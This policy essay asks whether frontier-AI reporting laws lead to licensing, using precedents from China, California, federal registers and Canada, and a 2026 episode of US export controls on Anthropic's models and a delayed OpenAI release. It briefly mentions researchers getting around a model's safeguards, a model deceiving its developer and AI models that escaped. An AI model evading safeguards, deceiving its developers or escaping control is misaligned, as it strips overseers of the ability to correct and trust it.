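Reporting laws create few beneficiaries of this kind. Some lawyers and compliance staff will earn a living from them, but most work for the companies that would have to apply for licences. Audit laws create a clearer interest group, because some firms' income will depend on the Illinois requirement once it begins.

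Auditors would gain from rules that required more frequent or more thorough audits. Whether they would also gain from licensing depends on who tests the models. They would have guaranteed customers if developers had to submit an auditor's certificate with each application, but developers might stop paying for private audits if government scientists did the testing. Auditors could therefore lobby for a system in which private firms approve models and against one in which the state does.

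A law can also weaken the people who would oppose the next one. Volokh notes that banning marijuana makes its users reluctant to speak in their own defence. A reporting law does not turn developers into criminals, but a developer that had filed false reports would have little credibility when arguing against licensing. A developer with a clean record might be more persuasive than before. An onerous gun register might reduce the number of gun owners, but a reporting law does not reduce the number of developers much, because complying costs little compared with training a frontier model.

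The industry has become more organised since legislators began to consider these laws. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in funding. Super PACs may spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. Leading the Future's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta also set up super PACs that year, including one for Californian elections.

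In November 2025, Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Legislators elsewhere could easily see that sponsoring even a bill without a licensing clause might bring a multimillion-dollar campaign against them. For a legislator weighing the political risk of a licensing bill, this was probably more striking evidence than the passage of a diluted reporting law. The threat would deter legislators much less if targeted candidates kept winning.

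The dates suggest this super PAC money was not a reaction to reporting laws already in force. Leading the Future began before California had enacted SB 53, though after the New York legislature had passed its stricter version of RAISE. Its backers were responding to bills and the prospect of many more. They might have raised as much if every bill had narrowly failed, so the super PACs are better evidence that proposing regulation provokes resistance than that enacting it does.

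Supporters of regulation have organised too. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched a rival group, Public First, in November 2025. Anthropic, which had backed SB 53, gave $20 million to the group's political arm in February 2026. That money may help legislators who want more transparency or testing, but it won't necessarily help those who want to go as far as licensing.

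Attacking the sponsor of a modest law is an example of what Volokh calls the ad hominem heuristic in *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* (The Volokh Conspiracy). A person who strongly opposes a strict law may fight even a mild one to make its supporters look like losers. Volokh thinks this can be a sensible policy, but it tempts people to hide their real reasons.

One remedy Volokh discusses is a bargain in which both sides win something. For AI, Congress could impose reporting duties on frontier developers and forbid states to require licences. Supporters of transparency would get a national law, and developers would no longer have to fear state licensing bills. But a later Congress could repeal the ban on state licences and keep the reporting duties. Volokh asks whether established interest groups, which deal with the same legislators year after year, could make such promises reliable,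 and leaves the question open.

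## Registries that led to permission requirements and registries that did not

The history of older reporting duties shows what legislators, officials and judges did once such a duty was in force, whereas experiments and polls can suggest how a mechanism might work. The seven duties in this table had different outcomes.

| First duty | What followed | Time between them | Did a permission requirement follow? |
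|---|---|---|---|
| China: companies file details of recommendation algorithms (2022) | Officials test public generative AI models before launch | About a year and a half | Yes, in practice |
| California: data brokers join a public register (2019) | Brokers must delete people's data on request | Four years to the new law, seven to the duty | No |
| California: public agencies report on the environmental effects of their projects (1970) | The duty extends to private projects that need a permit | Two years | No; the permits already existed |
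| US: factories report releases of toxic chemicals (1986) | The duty covers more chemicals and industries | Eight years to the largest expansion | Not under the reporting law |
| US: companies report crashes of automated vehicles (2021) | The government asks for fewer reports and allows more time | Four years | No federal one |
| US: companies report who really owns them (2021) | The government exempts American companies | Four years from the law, 15 months from the first filings | No |
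| Canada: owners register rifles and shotguns (1995) | Parliament abolishes the register | 17 years | No; the same law already required a licence |

The first three duties led to something more demanding, but only China's led to anything like licensing.

### China's algorithm filings

In March 2022, China began requiring companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, points out that companies had until 10 working days after launching a service to file, which suggests that the rule's drafters intended registration rather than approval. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the requirement drew little notice at first, and analysts did not see what the filings looked like until August 2022, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published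 the first thirty.

In July 2023, China issued rules for generative AI that require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The written filing requirements therefore changed very little, but in practice officials added a second, much harder filing for models that the public can use. A company must give the authorities test accounts before launch, and may have to retrain its model several times before they are satisfied. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

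Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they felt a model was safe. They may disagree partly because there are two procedures, and the original filing is still largely a formality. Digital Policy Alert's *Published third CAC domestic deep synthesis service algorithm filing list* also mixes the two terms, classing the filing as a business registration requirement but describing the CAC as having authorised the algorithms on its list.

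The second procedure is de facto licensing. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but it has to keep the model offline in the meantime. By August 2024, 190 models had completed the procedure. The government publishes only successful filings, so there is no count of the models that had not. The news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had been registered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to release them.

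China's algorithm registry is the best example of mission creep among the seven cases. Officials turned a filing requirement into an approval requirement without seeking a new law, using a procedure that companies already knew. Sheehan describes the registry as a tool that grew into a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance.

China might have required approvals even if it had never created the registry. The 2022 rules already required security assessments as well as filings, so they went beyond reporting from the start. China had also introduced a security assessment for new technologies in 2018, and the April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules referred to it. Some lawyers at first called the new procedure "security assessment 2.0". A government that controls what people may publish online was always likely to want to check chatbots before the public could use them. If the chance of an approval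 requirement was 90% without the algorithm registry and 95% with it, the slippage probability was only 5 percentage points, even though approval did follow.

A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the harder procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024, the head of the CAC promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs.

### California's data brokers

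California's data broker law is a closer precedent for SB 53 because the same legislature wrote both. A data broker collects and sells personal information about people it has no direct relationship with. A 2019 law required brokers to register with the state each year and pay a fee. According to LexBlog, the Delete Act of 2023 moved the registry to the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, made brokers disclose much more and raised the penalties. It also directed CalPrivacy to build a website where people could ask every registered broker to delete their data.

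The website opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers have had to act on the requests since 1 August. They face fines of $200 a day for each consumer whose request they fail to process. Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) calculates that a broker that ignored requests from 5,000 consumers for 45 days could owe $45 million. Brokers must also undergo audits every three years from 2028, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* (2026) notes that legislators have already tightened the law again by shortening the deletion cycle from 45 days to 30.

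Lower enforcement costs explain part of this. A website that sends one request to every broker needs a list of brokers, and the 2019 law had produced one. Disappointment with the first law also contributed. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* says that people still had to send a separate request to each of hundreds of brokers, and that the Delete Act was meant to close this gap. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse co-sponsored the Act, so it had reason to stress the gap, but its account is still unusually direct evidence that campaigners used the limits of a register to argue for a stricter law.

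However, Californians wanted control over their data before the register existed. A 2018 privacy law let them ask a business to delete information it had collected from them, but it did little about brokers that got the information elsewhere. The Delete Act extended that right to brokers, and its supporters might have proposed a register and a deletion duty together if the 2019 law creating the register had failed.

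According to Clark Hill's *Is Your Business a Data Broker* (2026), four states regulate data brokers, but only California has a universal deletion system. Texas and Oregon passed their laws in 2023, so they have had little time to add one. Vermont is a better comparison because it passed its law in 2018, a year before California. It still had no such system by January 2026, which suggests that California's political climate was at least as important as its register.

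Even in California, nobody needs approval to become a data broker, and the duty to delete is a binding standard. Another recent law requires brokers to disclose whether they have sold data to generative AI developers, but as TechInformed (2026) points out, it does not forbid the sales. If SB 53 developed in the same way, frontier developers could face heavier duties by about 2029, but they would still be able to release a model without approval.

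### CEQA and the meaning of "project"

CEQA, the 1970 environmental law that OpenAI invoked against SB 53, required public agencies to write an environmental impact report on any project they intended to carry out that might significantly affect the environment. Most people assumed this applied only to the government's own projects, such as roads and dams.

In 1971, the company International Recreation applied to build 184 condominiums at Mammoth Lakes, in a mountain county of about 4,000 people. The county's planners approved the permit 16 days later without an impact report, and local residents sued. The California Supreme Court sided with the residents in September 1972. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors*, Mosk (1972) wrote for six of the seven justices and held that an agency had to write an impact report before granting a permit for a private project that could significantly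 affect the environment.

The Act did not define "project", so Mosk relied on its statement of purpose, in which legislators had written that agencies that regulate private activities should give major consideration to preventing environmental damage. Granting permits is one of the most common ways to regulate, so Mosk concluded that the reports had to cover permits too. Evidence of what individual legislators had intended was useless because it conflicted. The Act's main author swore that he had meant to include private projects, but another member of the Assembly took the opposite view. The state's Attorney General and the legislature's lawyers also disagreed with each other.

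The ruling also made the Act much better known. Rossmann (1997), in *The 25-Year Legacy of Friends of Mammoth*, recalls that the district attorney of a neighbouring county learned of the Act from news of the decision. The district attorney then used it to sue Los Angeles over its groundwater pumping, a public project that the Act had covered all along. That case lasted until 1997.

Legislators as well as judges contributed to this slide. According to Rossmann, who had worked for one of the justices, the legislature endorsed the court's reading of "project" later in 1972. In 1976 it endorsed the opinion's statement that agencies should not approve a damaging project if they could reduce the harm or had a feasible alternative. Both votes fit Volokh's account of a changed baseline because they came after the ruling had changed the law, but the legislators may simply have agreed with the court.

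The federal law on which California had modelled its Act developed differently. Rossmann counts 15 cases that the US Supreme Court had heard on that law, and in all 15 it had restrained lower courts' use of it. Two similar reporting duties therefore acquired very different force, partly because different judges interpreted them.

CEQA is still a poor example of reporting leading to licensing, because the builders at Mammoth Lakes already needed a permit. The court added a report to that existing requirement, which made permits slower to obtain and easier to challenge. A Californian AI developer does not need a permit to release a model, so even if a court read SB 53's reporting duties broadly, it would have no approval decision to attach them to and could not use the same reasoning to delay a release. If legislators later created a licence, lawsuits over whether officials had properly considered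 the safety documents could slow approvals, which is closer to what OpenAI feared.

A duty of this kind can take a long time to undo. In June 2025, California exempted most new housing in built-up areas from the California Environmental Quality Act, after decades of complaints that lawsuits under the act blocked housing.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress passed a law requiring American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Forty years later, the law does not require anyone to get permission to release a chemical.

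The EPA expanded the reporting duty, nearly doubling the list of chemicals in 1994 and adding seven industries in 1997. It relaxed some of the rules in 2006, and Congress restored them in 2009. This is mission creep of a sort, but it produced more reports without giving the EPA the power to refuse permission.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half in little more than a decade, though some of the fall came from changes in how companies estimated them. If publicity persuades companies to cut pollution, it also weakens the argument for a stricter law, and the reporting duty would then make licensing less likely.

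The Toxics Release Inventory probably helped bring about a permit requirement in another law. Its first figures showed that factories released more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and supporters of a stricter Clean Air Act cited them. In 1990, Congress ordered the EPA to set standards for 189 air pollutants and required large sources of pollution to hold operating permits. However, the same law also dealt with acid rain and smog, and its supporters had been trying to pass one for most of the 1980s. Many factories also already needed other pollution permits. The reporting statute itself shows no slippage, but the case may count as slippage through learning if pollution law as a whole is considered.

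### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021. It imposed this duty by an order under its existing powers, so it could also change the order without a new law. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a serious crash, up from one in earlier versions. Companies no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle with driver assistance needed towing, but they still must if the vehicle was fully automated. In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), an NHTSA lawyer said the changes would let manufacturers develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process.

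NHTSA already had strong powers, so crash reports did not have to lead to new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains that the agency can investigate defects and issue recalls, and has done both with vehicles that use automated technology. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need federal approval for each model. Some states do require permission. California has required a permit to test automated vehicles on public roads since 2014, seven years before the federal reporting order.

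NHTSA is now planning stricter rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to set standards for how automated vehicles behave on the road, with tests to measure performance. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. It is also removing rules written for human drivers, such as the requirement for a brake pedal. The new standards would be binding, but manufacturers could check their own compliance. They are part of an effort to get more automated vehicles onto the road.

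The reporting order seems to have contributed little to this plan. The mishaps that prompted the plan include cars that drove through construction zones at speed, failed to stop for school buses or got in the way of emergency crews. The order covers crashes, and a car can do all of these things without crashing. As with the AI models that escaped in July 2026, companies did not have to report most of the incidents that alarmed officials.

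Congress may cut the reports further. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a bill that would replace the order with a national database and stop states from requiring the same crash reports. In testimony to Congress, Brooks (2026) objected that the bill would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already does and would let companies deploy vehicles commercially without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. Versions of the bill failed in 2017 and 2021. NHTSA has requested approval to keep the reporting duty, in its streamlined form, for another three years (NHTSA, 2026).

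### Two registers that governments dismantled

In 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who really owned or controlled them. Companies began filing in January 2024. According to BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations* (2026), court challenges disrupted enforcement, and the Treasury effectively ended the duty for American companies in March 2025. The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

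Congress did not repeal the Act. According to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic Entities Off the Hook for Beneficial Ownership Reporting Under Final Rule*, the Treasury relied on a clause that lets it exempt companies under certain conditions. Opponents of reporting laws usually fear official discretion, but here it removed the duty from millions of businesses. A later administration might try to restore the duty, and Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) warns that this may not be the end of the Act for American companies. But that administration would have to collect the information again, because the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that it would delete what Americans had already filed. Regulators enforcing a stricter law would therefore lose most of the effort the register might have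 saved them.

Canada's long-gun registry is the closest real case to Volokh's example of gun registration. A 1995 law required owners of rifles and shotguns to hold a licence and register their guns. The government had expected the firearms programme to cost taxpayers about C$2 million after fees, but in 2002 the Auditor General warned that the cost would exceed C$1 billion. A Conservative government abolished the registry in 2012 and had the records destroyed, except for Quebec's, which were kept until the province lost a court case in 2015. Quebec then set up its own registry.

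The licence requirement remained after the registry ended, so the stricter rule outlasted the milder one, the opposite of what one would expect from a slippery slope argument. This may be because voters could see the purpose of licences, such as checking whether a buyer had a history of violence, but had come to associate the registry with waste.

Canada moved towards confiscation even after it ended its long-gun registry in 2012. In May 2020, after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, the government banned about 1,500 models of firearm and promised to buy them back. Officials still had records of some of these guns, which belonged to a restricted class that owners had to register, but they had no national record of those that had been ordinary rifles. The missing records made the ban harder to enforce but did not prevent it.

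### Why memorable cases mislead

Seven cases chosen for their different outcomes cannot show how often reporting duties lead to permission requirements. People who argue about slippery slopes usually choose less representative cases, because they remember the reporting laws that led to permission requirements, and registries that never led to them seldom make the news.

Suppose legislatures have passed 200 reporting laws, and permission requirements followed 20 of them. If people remember 80% of those 20 laws and 5% of the other 180, they will remember 16 laws that were followed by permission requirements and nine that were not. They will think permission requirements follow 64% of reporting laws, when the true figure is 10%.

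Even the true figure would not be the slippage probability, because legislatures tend both to require reports about activities that worry them and to license those activities. If 10% of equally worrying activities that never had a reporting law also came to require permission, reporting would have made no difference. To find out, a researcher would need a full list of reporting laws, a comparison group, and a fixed period over which to follow both. No such list seems to exist, and compiling one would be difficult because thousands of statutes contain some duty to report.

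The period chosen can also change how a registry is classified. In early 2024, the ownership register looked like an example of growing state power, because millions of companies were having to file for the first time. Fifteen months later, it looked like an example of shrinking state power. The first American AI reporting law is less than two years old, so it may be too early to classify these laws.

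### Volokh's forecast about same-sex marriage

Another way to avoid choosing cases by their outcome is to write down a prediction first. In *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, Volokh (2005) did this for the fear that recognising same-sex marriage would lead to recognition of polygamy, and for the fear that it would lead to wider bans on private discrimination against gay people. He supported same-sex marriage, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate either danger.

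Volokh began with a history that seemed to support the critics. In 1965, the US Supreme Court ruled that married couples had a right to use contraceptives, and several justices gave assurances that the decision did not threaten laws against homosexuality. In 2003, the Court cited that decision as a starting point when it struck down such laws. In 1989, a newspaper assured readers that a proposed anti-discrimination law would not put Massachusetts on a slippery slope to gay marriage, but its highest court later relied partly on the state's anti-discrimination law when it required the legislature to recognise such marriages.

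He did not treat this sequence as proof, because changing attitudes to sex might have caused both the earlier and the later decisions without the first affecting the second. He also looked for warnings that had proved wrong. In 1872, Tennessee's highest court refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, partly because it thought this would oblige the state to accept incest and polygamy. American courts later accepted interracial marriage without accepting incest or polygamy.

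Volokh examined how same-sex marriage might lead to legal polygamy. People who came to believe that everyone has a right to marry whomever they choose might apply that principle to polygamy, and others might think the law should treat unconventional marriages equally. But polygamists were few and had no strong allies on the left or right, so he concluded that same-sex marriage would raise the chance of legal polygamy "from minuscule to merely very small". He took the fear about discrimination laws more seriously, because some states already had such laws and a strong movement wanted more.

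More than twenty years later, no American state recognises polygamous marriages, although same-sex marriage has been legal throughout the country since 2015. However, the share of Americans who consider polygamy morally acceptable rose from 6% in a Gallup poll that Volokh cited in 2005 to about 20% by 2020. His attitude mechanism would predict this rise, but Americans also became more tolerant of other things, such as divorce and having children outside marriage. In 2020 Utah, where most American polygamists live, reduced the penalty for polygamy among consenting adults to roughly that for a traffic offence.

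The result for discrimination laws is mixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that employers may not fire people for being gay, but it based this on a 1964 ban on sex discrimination, whose text would have been the same if same-sex marriage had remained illegal. In 2023, it ruled that a web designer could refuse to make wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the state could not force her to express a message she disagreed with. Volokh had suggested that constitutional law might limit this slope.

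A single correct forecast is weak evidence that people can predict slippage. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of legal polygamy by now at 2% and another at 20%. The first then gave a 98% chance to the actual outcome, no legal polygamy, and the second gave it 80%. An observer who began by trusting them equally should now favour the first by only 55 to 45. Showing whether people can predict slippage at all would take many such forecasts, including some about events that did happen.

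Volokh's method is still useful for AI because it requires a critic to identify who would push for the second step. He thought a plausible argument and some slippery slope effects were not enough without a broadly supported movement. Licensing AI developers has more public support than polygamy ever had, so his reason for dismissing the slope to polygamy does not apply to licensing. The fear about discrimination laws is a closer parallel, since there too a movement already wanted the second step and some governments had taken it.

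### Whether American AI laws resemble the cases that grew

China's filing duty had the features commonly thought to make a register dangerous: one authority ran it, the rules were vague about which services they covered, and companies had little hope of winning in court if officials refused a filing. The Californian cases do not fit this pattern. The legislature, not an agency, turned the data broker register into a deletion law. Under CEQA, hundreds of agencies wrote their own reports, so no central authority had discretion, and a powerful court extended the law.

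Reporting duties both grew and shrank where agencies had discretion over them. The CAC used its discretion to demand more, while the Treasury and NHTSA used theirs to demand less. Discretion lets whoever controls the agency change a reporting duty quickly, so its effect depends on what they want. Courts can also have either effect, since judges strengthened CEQA and disrupted the ownership register.

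In all three cases where the duty grew, the next step could build on something already in place. China had a filing procedure, California had a list of brokers, and the builders at Mammoth Lakes already needed a permit. The American AI laws provide safety documents and, in New York and Illinois, lists of large developers to build on, but no permit.

In New York, the main risk is the Chinese route, in which officials delay accepting a filing. Officials who disliked a company's safety plans could keep asking for more information before accepting its disclosure statement. Unlike a Chinese company, the developer could ask a judge to order the office to accept a complete statement, under a state procedure for compelling officials to perform non-discretionary duties. But it might choose to answer the questions instead if that would take a week and a lawsuit would take months.

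The CAC also had an easier job than an American office would have. The insiders who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that the CAC's tests focus on what a chatbot says, which an official with a test account can check by asking it questions. An office in New York that wanted to hold back a model until it was safe from catastrophic misuse would first have to decide what to test.

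## A rival explanation: a security scare and existing legal powers

In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its new models, and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than six months. The timing fits the slide from reporting to permission that critics had predicted. The rival explanation is that the models' hacking abilities alarmed officials, who used powers Congress had given them in 2018. If so, the reporting laws may have contributed nothing.

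### The sequence in 2026

| Date | What happened | Did the law compel the company? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities | No |
| 5 May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to let a federal centre test their models before release | No |
| 2 June | President Trump orders officials to design a voluntary review of the most capable models | No |
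| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | No |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreigners' access to both models | Yes |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request | No |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the licence requirement | The duty ends |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public after officials agree | No |
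| 1 August | Officials complete the review framework but do not publish it | No |
| September | Six companies make safety commitments in an accord with the White House | No |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for those commitments | No |

The process began with the Mythos announcement, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Some officials then spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reports, but both the May draft and the final version of the President's order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials also considered a 90-day review period before settling on 30 days, according to Mondaq.

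The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a framework that developers may join. They can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

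Anthropic released its two models, Fable and Mythos, a week later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group working on cyber defence. In one of the company's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

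Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Its directive reached Anthropic on 12 June. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Digital Policy Alert records that the directive stayed in force until 30 June.

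### An export licence for two models

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department often sends such letters to companies that export semiconductors to China. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic.

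Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation allows controls on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also counted use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

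One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The department withdrew the controls within weeks, so the courts may never decide whether the 2018 Act authorized them. Officials were able to stop the models using existing law, whether or not they would have won the case.

This was licensing in a literal but narrow sense. The letter applied to two models from one company, and Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. But the effect was close to that of a refused release licence, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the outcome in similar terms. When he withdrew the controls, he wrote that a "license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude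 Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that he also said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

### De facto licensing or voluntary cooperation

OpenAI's case matters more to the objection because no letter or statute required the company to wait. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

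CAISI, the federal testing centre, then ran more tests, and OpenAI made changes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not say what the changes were, according to a July report in Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that officials then gave the company a "green light". The public got the model 13 days after the limited preview began. Altman had said that OpenAI was planning an open launch on the day the preview began, so the request delayed the release.

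The Center for American Progress argues that these events add up to de facto licensing. The administration sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it, without a statute from Congress. In the Center's view, no single step creates such a system, but the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its newest products overnight.

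The think tank says that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let the President restrict models temporarily. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. Officials could, for example, give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other, without anyone finding out.

The administration describes the arrangement as voluntary. When it finished the review framework in August, a White House official quoted by The Next Web called it "the voluntary framework" and said that discussions with industry were under way. The order lets developers submit models but does not require them to. It gives the government access for up to 30 days but no veto at the end. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless saw "mandatory implications" in the order, even before the dispute over GPT-5.6.

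GPT-5.6 is a clear case of de facto licensing, but it is harder to tell whether such licensing has become normal. The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted in August that outsiders did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. If a developer submitted a model, received no objection and released it on schedule, the public could not tell this apart from approval. Officials could easily fix this by publishing the rules.

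Neither company wanted the case-by-case process to last. OpenAI said that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default". Both companies asked for a formal review process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), and Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute. Informal permission therefore gave two leading developers a reason to ask for formal rules, and this slippage did not depend on reporting.

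The White House has since turned to audits. In October it unveiled the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The task force adopted its charter within days, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The six companies in the September accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January, they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

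Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In early December the companies still had more than three weeks to appoint them. The federal government required a licence for two models in June and only later asked companies for audits. On a gradual slope from reporting through audits to licensing, the audits would have come first.

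The testing centre may also be losing some independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. If the same advisers can direct the testers and ask companies to delay a release, developers will find it harder to treat a request for more tests as optional.

### Looking for a link to the reporting laws

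To hold back a model, officials needed to learn of a danger, decide which models were dangerous, test them and find a legal power to act. Reporting laws could have helped with any of these steps, but there is no sign that they did.

The news came from Anthropic's announcement and Amazon's research. SB 53 would probably not have required anyone to report the method of getting around Fable's safeguards, because it had caused no injury and did not involve the model deceiving its developer. Published accounts of the episode mention no filing under a state law. A confidential filing might have reached Washington, but Amazon's report was a more direct source for officials.

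The June order does not use the states' definitions either. SB 53's threshold depends on the computing power used to train a model, while the NSA's classified threshold depends on the model's hacking ability. The Commerce Department's letter named the models it covered, so it needed no general definition.

No state reporting office tested the models. California's Office of Emergency Services does not evaluate models before release, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The power to require a licence came from the 2018 Act, which Congress passed before any state had a frontier AI law.

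Two other possible links to SB 53 are weaker. First, OpenAI defended GPT-5.6 by saying that it had not reached the "critical" level in its preparedness framework, which is the type of document that SB 53 requires. But OpenAI first published such a framework in 2023, when no law required it. Second, it seems unlikely that the Californian law made federal officials more comfortable with placing demands on developers, because this administration had spent much of the previous year trying to limit state regulation. A December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy, which CSIS lists among the documents that set this direction, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

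The hacking scare and the export-control law therefore seem sufficient to explain the June measures. Nobody can test whether the measures would have happened without SB 53, but there is no visible link between the two.

### The 2023 order and the testing agreements

A critic could look for the first step in an earlier reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the models from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when President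 Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

The same department imposed the licence requirement in June 2026, less than 17 months after the revocation. By then developers had no general duty to report to it, and its power to issue the letter came from a different law. The administration had abolished federal reporting but still required permission, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reporting must come first. However, experience under the Biden order could have made some officials more willing to intervene.

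The 2023 order's clearest legacy is its computing threshold, which California, New York and Illinois later used in their reporting laws. The federal government did not use that threshold when it decided which models needed review.

Voluntary testing is a more plausible first step. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the government in August 2024, more than a year before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with CAISI in May 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Semafor reported before the August briefing that the new federal framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Anthropic said its new commitments, which include giving the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, build on nearly two years of such work.

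These agreements gave the government access to unreleased models, staff who could test them and a routine for discussing the results. Reporting laws mostly do not provide these things. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the limited release. Without that contact, the White House might not have known enough about the model to ask OpenAI to hold it back. CAISI's tests also gave officials a basis for allowing the full release, which made a temporary restriction more practical.

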